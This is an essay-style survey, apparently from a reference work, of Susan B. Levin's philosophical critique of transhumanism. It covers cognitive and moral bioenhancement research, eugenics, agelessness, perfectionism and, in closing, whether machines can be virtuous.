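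Levin calls the underlying view of human nature an extreme form of rational essentialism, the view that reason is what is essential and most valuable in people. Aristotle was a rational essentialist too, but he wanted desire and emotion to work in harmony with reason. Anger is Levin's main example of the difference. Savulescu and Kahane say parents have strong reasons to prevent even an innate tendency to negative feeling in their children. Aristotle thought people could feel too little anger as well as too much, and that anyone who stayed calm at things that ought to provoke anger was a fool. He held that virtue lay in being angry with the right person, to the right degree and for the right reason. Levin adds that removing the capacity for strong anger would remove an important motive for fighting injustice.

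The criticism is effective against Savulescu and Kahane but less so against Bostrom. In his essay, he includes the appreciation of music, humour and spirituality under cognition, and he wants posthumans to respond with appropriate feeling. Levin can still object that Bostrom says little about what makes a feeling appropriate, the question Aristotle concentrated on.

In *The Future of Knowing and Values* (2017), Levin extended the argument to the mass collection of data by companies and governments. She argued that these companies and governments, like transhumanists who put their hopes in artificial intelligence, assume that knowledge is information and that technologies are neutral in value. She set Plato's critique of rhetoric against both assumptions. The comparison is apt because Gorgias, in the dialogue named after him, defends rhetoric as a neutral skill and says nobody should blame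 the teacher if a pupil misuses it. Socrates replies in effect that a power to persuade is not worth much without knowledge of what is just.

### What stimulants do

Transhumanists often treat stimulants as proof that cognitive enhancement already works. Students and professionals take methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, without having the attention disorder doctors prescribe it for. Levin argues from the research that a stimulant may improve memory while impairing cognitive control. It may also help people who start with low scores but do nothing for those who start with high ones, or make them worse, particularly at creative tasks. A common explanation is that performance rises with the level of a chemical messenger such as dopamine up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U, so a drug can worsen the performance of someone already near the peak. Levin also suspects that some of the apparent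 benefit comes from greater motivation.

The review *Cognitive enhancement with methylphenidate and modafinil* (2015) found little evidence that either drug usefully enhances cognition in well-rested people. Later work is slightly more favourable. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) pooled the placebo-controlled trials and found that methylphenidate had an overall benefit of about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The benefit for recall was about twice as large. Modafinil had a smaller effect, and amphetamine had no reliable effect. Methylphenidate also slightly improved the ability to hold back a response, so Levin's trade-off between memory and control does not appear in every task.

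*Not so smart?* (2023), an experiment by Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, supports her more strongly. Forty volunteers took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo on separate occasions. Each time, they chose items to pack in a knapsack of limited capacity, trying to make the contents worth as much as possible. They worked harder on the drugs, but the value of what they packed fell. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. The drugs increased the volunteers' motivation but reduced the quality of their effort, much as Levin had suggested.

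We can infer little from this about what a future technology could do, but transhumanists do lose a piece of evidence they had relied on. A defender of stimulants might welcome the uneven effects, because a drug that mainly helped the weakest performers would reduce inequality. But that argument supports bringing people up to the ordinary human range, and transhumanists want to take people far beyond it.

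### Changing behaviour and improving character

Levin wrote *Moral Deficits, Moral Motivation and the Feasibility of Moral Bioenhancement* (2019) with the bioethicist Fabrice Jotterand. They argue that Persson and Savulescu regard ordinary human weakness as an illness and then propose a remedy for only part of it. Persson and Savulescu think people mostly know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. For Jotterand and Levin, moral motivation involves thought as well as feeling. More feeling would not help someone who is overcome by pity and gives away more than he can afford, or someone who rushes into a burning building to save a thing that could easily be replaced.

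Persson and Savulescu had claimed that moral bioenhancement was already more than a theoretical possibility. In *Susan B. Levin's "Posthuman Bliss?"* (2021), a post for the Page 99 Test blog, Levin replies that they confuse the claim that drugs can affect behaviour with the claim that drugs can improve character. Hardly anybody doubts the first, but it is much harder to show that a drug can improve character in the particular ways their programme needs.

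Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, looked like the most promising candidate. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, then let them send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the stranger could return some of it or keep it all. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 on the placebo. But trusting a stranger with money is not the same as being altruistic or just, and it is sometimes foolish. Levin also cites evidence that oxytocin sharpens the division between a person's own group and outsiders, which would be a serious defect in a remedy for people who already care too little about strangers. Declerck and colleagues (2020), one of whom had worked on the 2005 experiment, repeated it with more than 600 participants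 and found no effect on trust under the original conditions.

The evidence on serotonin comes largely from citalopram, an antidepressant that raises its level in the brain. Crockett and colleagues (2010) found that volunteers who took it became more reluctant to approve of harming one person to save several. The volunteers also played a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. On citalopram, people rejected fewer unfair offers. They were less willing to harm another player but also less willing to punish unfairness, which is hard to call a stronger sense of justice. The effects were greatest in people who were already empathetic and so needed the drug least. Levin adds that too much serotonin is toxic, that the brain makes less of its own when a drug supplies more, and that withdrawal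 can bring on anger and mood swings. She thinks genetic change would be no easier, because genes affect traits such as kindness only indirectly.

Persson and Savulescu's best answer is that they never proposed oxytocin or citalopram as a finished treatment. They wanted to stop people from giving up on the research too early. They also expected biomedical means to work alongside moral education, by helping people come sooner to be moved by principles they already accept. Someone who believes he should help distant strangers, but doesn't care enough to do it, might reasonably want such help. Afterwards he would act for the same reasons as people who are naturally generous, and nobody thinks that being born generous keeps them from having good characters.

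This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a drug could never contribute to virtue. Aristotle thought that people turn their natural tendencies into virtues through practice and judgement, and a drug might conceivably improve those tendencies. But the reply also retreats from the claim that moral bioenhancement "has been practised", since the experiments have produced only short-lived changes in laboratory games. Levin overreaches in the other direction when she says that the way human beings are built means biotechnology could never change them as transhumanists hope, since disappointing results for two chemicals cannot establish that.

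## Posthuman Bliss? and the writings that followed

Levin's articles had each criticised one part of transhumanism. In *Posthuman Bliss? The Failed Promise of Transhumanism* (2021) she set out to criticise the whole of it, starting from its assumptions. She already thought that objections to its likely results, such as inequality, were too easy to answer. She told the APA that such objections also give transhumanists an unearned advantage, because by the time anyone has to manage the technologies, society has already made the more important choice. She cites Plato's remark in the *Republic* (551a) that people practise what they value and neglect what they don't. She explained to Ebbets that public money is limited, so a country that spent it on creating posthumans would have less for schools, clean air and clean water. And if human beings replaced themselves with another kind of creature,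 they could not reverse the decision.

Levin has to prove more than she would if she objected only to inequality. She must show both that transhumanists share the assumptions she attacks and that those assumptions are wrong. She had not planned to write so much about science, but she found transhumanists' scientific claims cursory and sometimes out of date.

### Reason and emotion

Transhumanists want to increase reason, and some also want to remove the capacity for feelings such as anger and grief. Levin argues that this plan assumes a mind made of separate parts, each with its own brain machinery, so that engineers could strengthen one and remove another. Two psychological theories encourage this view of the mind. Basic-emotion theorists believe in a small set of inborn emotions, each with a dedicated brain system. Dual-process theorists divide the mind into a fast, largely emotional system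 and a slower one that reasons.

Levin thinks appraisal theory has superseded both. According to this theory, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates what is happening. A woman whose friend fails to turn up will be angry if she thinks he forgot, and frightened if she thinks he has had an accident. The thought is part of the emotion, so nobody could remove the anger without changing the thinking. Levin prefers the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, and supports it with neuroscientific evidence that a person's emotional state affects every area of the brain, including those once thought to serve only reasoning. Aristotle had a similar view. In the *Rhetoric* he defines anger as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight, so anger includes a belief about what somebody did. Levin told the APA that one of her favourite findings is that Aristotle and contemporary science mostly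 agree about the mind, and that transhumanists are the outliers.

This is a good argument against deleting an emotion. It is weaker against changing one, because doctors already relieve depression with drugs even though mood and thought are closely connected. It also relies on one side of a dispute that Levin presents as more settled than it is, since some psychologists still defend the theory of basic emotions.

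In *An Aristotelian Resistance Against Transhumanism* (2022), Emanuele Martinelli questions Levin's description of transhumanists as rational essentialists. Many transhumanists say that human beings have no fixed essence, which is why they feel free to redesign them. Martinelli asks whether essentialism follows from transhumanism or is only a feature of how most transhumanists argue. He thinks a transhumanist could instead be a constructivist, who believes that people make their own nature and values.

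Martinelli seems right that nothing in transhumanism requires an essence. Someone could want a different body or a longer life simply because she chose it. Levin can reply that she is criticising published transhumanists, most of whom rank reason first, but then she has refuted only those writers' views and left open a version of transhumanism. One of Martinelli's examples is less convincing. He counts the belief that biotechnology could strengthen moral dispositions as constructivism, because this would change what is true about morality. But a person can believe that a drug might make people more just while thinking that justice itself would stay the same.

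### Free choice and the duty to enhance

When critics worry about coercion, transhumanists answer that individuals and parents would decide for themselves. Levin calls this procedural autonomy and says it rules out moral criticism of any decision, whether to enhance as far as possible, a little or not at all. But when arguing for their own position, transhumanists describe maximal enhancement as the only rational course, and some say that parents have a duty to choose it. Levin finds that this duty rests on utilitarian reasoning, in which the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being. Because utilitarians value only well-being for its own sake, they must be willing to give up autonomy when doing so would increase well-being. Governments use similar reasoning to require vaccination, and transhumanists compare enhancement with vaccines and fluoride in water. Levin concludes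 that a moral duty to enhance could become a legal one, which would put liberal democracy at risk.

Levin has some good evidence. Persson and Savulescu argued that moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, because one person without it could do too much harm. Aubrey de Grey speaks of a duty to abolish ageing, and he and his colleagues cite lower healthcare costs and greater productivity as benefits.

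But the conclusion does not follow from utilitarianism alone. People often think a choice is wrong without wanting to forbid it, and John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote one of the best-known defences of liberty. Levin also needs the premise that transhumanists would give liberty little weight if the promised benefits were large enough. That is plausible for Persson and Savulescu, but much less so for Bostrom, who does not even say that everyone ought to want to be posthuman. According to Martinelli, Levin holds that transhumanism invariably supports authoritarian politics. In her own summary for the APA, she makes the more cautious and more defensible claim that people may endanger liberal democracy by signing up to transhumanism.

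Levin also argues that utilitarians should reject transhumanism on their own terms. Utilitarians tie obligations to what science can deliver, and she thinks the science gives little reason to expect posthumans. This is one of her better arguments because it doesn't ask utilitarians to change their ethics. Their likely reply is that even a small chance of an enormous benefit is worth something. The dispute would then depend on how small the chance is and what else the money could buy.

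Levin also complains that transhumanists never say clearly what well-being is. Martinelli thinks she passed over a possible answer in the work of John Harris, a philosopher who supports enhancement. Harris describes a disability as a condition that someone "has a strong rational preference not to be in". Martinelli suggests reversing this, so that a person's well-being depends on how rationally desirable her conditions of life are. The definition is usable, but it requires a way to tell which preferences are rational. If one person would trade ten years of life for the capacity to grieve and another would not, Harris would need the account of a good life that Levin says is missing to decide which preference is rational.

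### Eugenics and information

Transhumanists usually answer comparisons with eugenics by contrasting the coercive Nazi state with their own respect for personal choice. Levin compares them with the British and American eugenicists whose movement preceded the Nazi one, a comparison she first made in a 2018 chapter, "Creating a Higher Breed". The biologist Julian Huxley belonged to that movement and, as she told Ebbets, introduced the word "transhumanism". These eugenicists were openly utilitarian and wanted to replace natural selection with rational control, raise intelligence and sociability, and reduce or eliminate antisocial emotions. The "Geneticists' Manifesto" of 1939 called the possible biological improvement of humanity "unlimited".

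The resemblance is real, but people condemn American eugenics above all because officials sterilised tens of thousands of people against their will and acted on prejudice about class, race and disability. Wanting more intelligent children is not the same offence. The manifesto is an awkward example for Levin because its signatories condemned racial prejudice and called for better social conditions. The signatories are a fairer comparison for modern transhumanists than the Nazis are, but also a less damaging one. The chapter therefore depends heavily on her argument that the promise of free choice is unreliable.

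Levin traces transhumanists' scientific mistakes to one belief, that reality and knowledge consist of units of information that people can isolate and rearrange. She dates this view to the Second World War, when codebreaking and early computers gave scientists a new vocabulary. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the activity of nerve cells as a kind of logical calculation, and ten years later James Watson and Francis Crick wrote of a code in DNA. Biologists later spoke of genetic programs and the book of life, and Levin thinks many people forgot that these were metaphors. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman assures human readers that they already have all the materials in front of them and need only become "master builders". Levin thinks such confidence makes sense only to someone who already regards a living body as information that engineers can rewrite.

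An idea's wartime origin does not make it false, and the genetic code is partly literal, since cells match each triplet of DNA letters that codes for an amino acid with that component of proteins. The metaphor becomes misleading when people move from proteins to a trait such as intelligence, which depends on upbringing, schooling and a great many genes, each with a tiny effect. Levin makes this narrower point in an essay for Slate. According to BioEdge's *Transhumanism under the microscope*, she accepts that genes influence human features but says transhumanists exaggerate their role in the traits they most want, which makes transhumanism a "scientific non-starter". The narrower point helps her case more, because a transhumanist could drop the theory that everything is information and still hope to edit genes.

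### Virtue for a democracy

Levin ends the book with an alternative to transhumanism, because she thinks people need another picture of a good life to resist its appeal. She had earlier preferred Plato to Aristotle as a guide for doctors, but here she starts from an Aristotelian idea of virtue. Aristotle thought only adult male citizens could be fully virtuous, but Levin opens virtue to everyone and adapts its content to a liberal democracy. She also wants primary schools to encourage children's concern for civic life.

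Levin's main example is Martin Luther King Jr. He appealed to American ideals of freedom and equality while fighting the injustice of American society, and his work connected personal character with political change. Levin also finds in him qualities, such as tenacity, that support the virtues without being virtues themselves. A tenacious person can pursue a bad cause, so tenacity is valuable only when combined with something like justice. King suits her argument because he sought large improvements in human life using abilities that people already have.

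Martinelli thinks the American history and politics in this chapter may mean little to readers elsewhere, and says it is the one chapter he might skip. Amar Singh, in his *Book Review* for the Nordic journal Fafnir, objects that Levin's solution is confined to liberal democracies and overlooks the different values of societies in Asia, Africa and the Arab world. Some of this narrowness was intentional, since Levin said she was adapting virtue ethics to America. But transhumanists make a proposal about the whole species, so an alternative should work in other societies too. Virtue ethics probably can, since Confucian thinkers also centre ethics on good character, but Levin would need other examples and perhaps other political institutions.

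Another reviewer regretted a gap in her use of Alasdair MacIntyre, who did much to revive virtue ethics. MacIntyre first explained the virtues through the practices and communities in which people learn them. Critics replied that he also needed an account of human nature, and he tried to supply one in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). Levin spends the first part of her book refuting transhumanists' account of human nature but does not discuss MacIntyre's, so her own account is less explicit than theirs. The omission is a pity because MacIntyre bases his account partly on the fact that people fall ill, grow old and depend on one another, which became one of Levin's themes three years after her book.

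The Hastings Center Report, a leading bioethics journal, published a much more favourable review, *Resisting Transhumanist Fantasies* (2022). In the passage that Smith College quotes, the reviewer calls the book "a comprehensive takedown of the transhumanist project". The reviewer was convinced that the enhancements were unlikely to work as imagined and that, if they did, people might lose the values and abilities that make humanity worth saving. Singh also recommended the book to scholars, though he joked that its constant quotations demanded an almost posthuman effort from the reader.

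### Disability and health

After the book, Levin continued to work on Plato, revising a handbook entry on his theories of language in 2023, but most of her new articles developed the book's themes. In *A World of Difference* (2023) she returned to disability. Savulescu and Guy Kahane had proposed "welfarism", the view that a condition is a disability if it tends to make a person's life worse in her circumstances. They said that this view shared important commitments with disability advocates, and it does avoid treating every unusual body as defective. According to PhilPeople, Levin argues that the agreement disappears when Savulescu and Kahane apply the view to having children. Under their Principle of Procreative Beneficence, parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Parents who followed this principle would usually avoid having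 a disabled child.

Savulescu and Kahane can answer that they exclude harm caused by prejudice when they judge whether a condition makes life worse. That helps them, but parents would still have to separate the effects of a condition from those of other people's attitudes and badly designed buildings, and make this prediction before the child existed.

Levin's other article of that year, on Hippocratic medicine and Plato, is about what a society should do for health. According to PhilPeople, she complains that the United States treats health as the absence of disease and relies mainly on healthcare to protect it, yet does worse on major measures of health than other wealthy countries. In later work she lists education, housing and the physical environment among the social causes of health that deserve more attention.

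### The case against agelessness

In *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024), Levin turns to the transhumanist hope of abolishing ageing. She borrows Martha Nussbaum's phrase "external transcendence" for the desire to escape the limits of human life altogether, and draws on Immanuel Kant to argue that engineering agelessness could not be a rational priority.

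She gives a version of the argument in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical* (2024). Kant held that people can understand only objects of possible human experience, which the mind organises in space and time and under concepts such as cause and substance. Levin argues that an ageless existence, like Kant's idea of God, lies outside those limits, so people can talk about it without knowing what they would be choosing. She accepts that, for the same reason, nobody can be confident that it would be worse. But it is transhumanists who are asking for a huge commitment, and Bostrom himself says that sound decisions about the future require "realistic pictures" of it. Levin also points out that he moves from saying that maturity takes longer than a human lifetime to claiming that any death before the end of the universe is premature if life is good. He goes from describing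 more of something familiar to describing something no one has experienced.

García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda (2024), in *An ageless body does not imply transhumanism*, reply that a person with an ageless body need not be posthuman. They argue that people who did not age would still experience time in much the same way, so we can discuss the prospect rationally. They also distinguish biological ageing, the body's decline, from chronological ageing, the passing of years, and argue that whatever is valuable about growing older comes from chronological ageing. They conclude that an ageless body would be better, and that biotechnology may help people achieve "internal transcendence", or excellence within a human life.

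The reply exposes a weakness in Levin's argument, since a woman of 90 with the body of a 30-year-old would still live in space and time, and Kant gives no reason to think her experience would be beyond understanding. Preventing physical decline would also still leave people time to develop practical wisdom, one of the goods Levin mentions, which Aristotle thought took decades to acquire. Levin's case against endless life is stronger. She points out that ageing is connected to other things people value, including children and the wish to protect what is fragile, so no one can remove it and assume that everything else will stay the same.

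Levin's main illustration has the same difficulty. In Simone de Beauvoir's novel *All Men Are Mortal*, Fosca accepts a cure for ageing and death, then finds that he can no longer love people as individuals or commit himself to anything. Levin explains that Fosca cannot be courageous because he has no life to risk. But Fosca cannot die at all. Someone who merely did not age could still drown or be shot, and would have more years to lose by risking their life.

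Levin responded in the same journal with "Reaffirming the Irrationality of Human Confidence that an Ageless Existence Would Be Better." Smith College's *Professor Susan B. Levin Publishes New Research* (2025) reports that the two pieces explore why the quest for agelessness is irrational and harmful to human flourishing. Levin can consistently claim both that people cannot judge an ageless existence and that pursuing it harms them, because the pursuit takes place among people who still grow old. The claim of harm needs evidence about society, which she sought elsewhere.

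### Transhumanist attitudes in ordinary life

In *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism*, Levin argues that defeating transhumanists would not be enough, because they build on attitudes that many other people share. The four she names are too much reliance on science and technology, a habit of dividing people into opposites such as young and old, a refusal to accept vulnerability, and a growing perfectionism. She does not say that people with these attitudes are transhumanists.

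Much of her evidence comes from the cosmetics market. Advertisers present ageing as a disease and a face cream as its cure, often citing a doctor or a clinical percentage. Some women in their twenties now have procedures, including surgery, to prevent signs of ageing, a practice the industry calls "prejuvenation". Levin thinks the opposites reinforce one another. If young means healthy and old means diseased, an older person already seems ill, and people who fear becoming old or disabled may avoid those who are. She calls this a form of Jean-Paul Sartre's "bad faith", self-deception about which facts of one's life one can change. Sartre usually had in mind people who exaggerate how fixed they are, whereas those who expect to escape ageing underestimate it.

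She distinguishes more carefully between kinds of perfectionism, and defends one of them. In Aristotle's sense, people perfect themselves by developing human capacities over a whole life, and old age may have something of its own to contribute. She objects to the pursuit of ever higher scores or a body without flaws. She takes her definition of the endless pursuit of higher standards from Thomas Curran and Andrew Hill, who analysed studies from 1989 to 2016 and found that perfectionism was increasing among students. Their finding is better evidence of a cultural change than advertisements are, but it concerns standards of achievement, whereas Levin says the demand for flawlessness drives the rejection of ageing. Advertisements show what companies expect customers to want, but not that someone who buys an anti-wrinkle cream denies that she will die or would vote to fund a posthuman future.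 Levin continued the theme in "The Urgency of Opposing Un-Radical Commitments" (2025).

### Whether machines can be virtuous

Levin's most recent work is "Why Machines Cannot Instantiate Virtue Ethics" (2026), a chapter in *Phenomenology & Posthumanism(s)*, edited by Allen Porter. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of lived experience. The bookseller Ex Libris lists her chapter in a part on humans, nonhumans and posthumans. According to PhilPeople, she is responding to machine ethicists who are dissatisfied with rules of duty and utilitarianism as models for moral machines and recommend Aristotle instead. She argues that virtuous machines seem plausible only to people who have fully accepted the informational view of human beings that she had earlier attributed to transhumanists.

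Other writers share the dissatisfaction she describes. One, who helps run an ethics institute at Northeastern University, had argued that utilitarian and Kantian ethics suited robots but not people. In *Why teach virtue to a robot* (Love of All Wisdom, 2026), he says he was wrong about the robots. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) had already argued for drawing on Aristotle in designing AI. Aristotle's appeal is understandable, because he thought people acquire virtue through practice and good examples, and many AI systems also learn from examples. In *The Aristotelian robot*, an engineer and a philosopher go further and call Aristotelian virtue ethics the most promising way to develop moral robots. They hold that people learn morality from others, and that it involves feeling before reason.

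That last claim brings them close to Levin's own account of emotion, but it makes their project harder, since they would have to explain how a robot could feel anything. For Aristotle, an act is fully virtuous only if the person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. But someone could think a machine is able to meet these conditions without believing that reality is made of information. Functionalists, for example, define mental states by what they do, and many would allow that a machine could have such states whatever the world is made of.

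Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, reach a conclusion like Levin's with a shorter argument. They argue that AI systems can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous. A designer could agree with them and still use Aristotle as a guide, because a machine's honest answer is useful to the person who receives it whether or not the machine has a character. The designer's harder problem is making the machine behave well in situations nobody foresaw. Groff and Symons (2023) doubt that machines have the practical wisdom to do this, which they think is neither following rules nor generalising from past cases.
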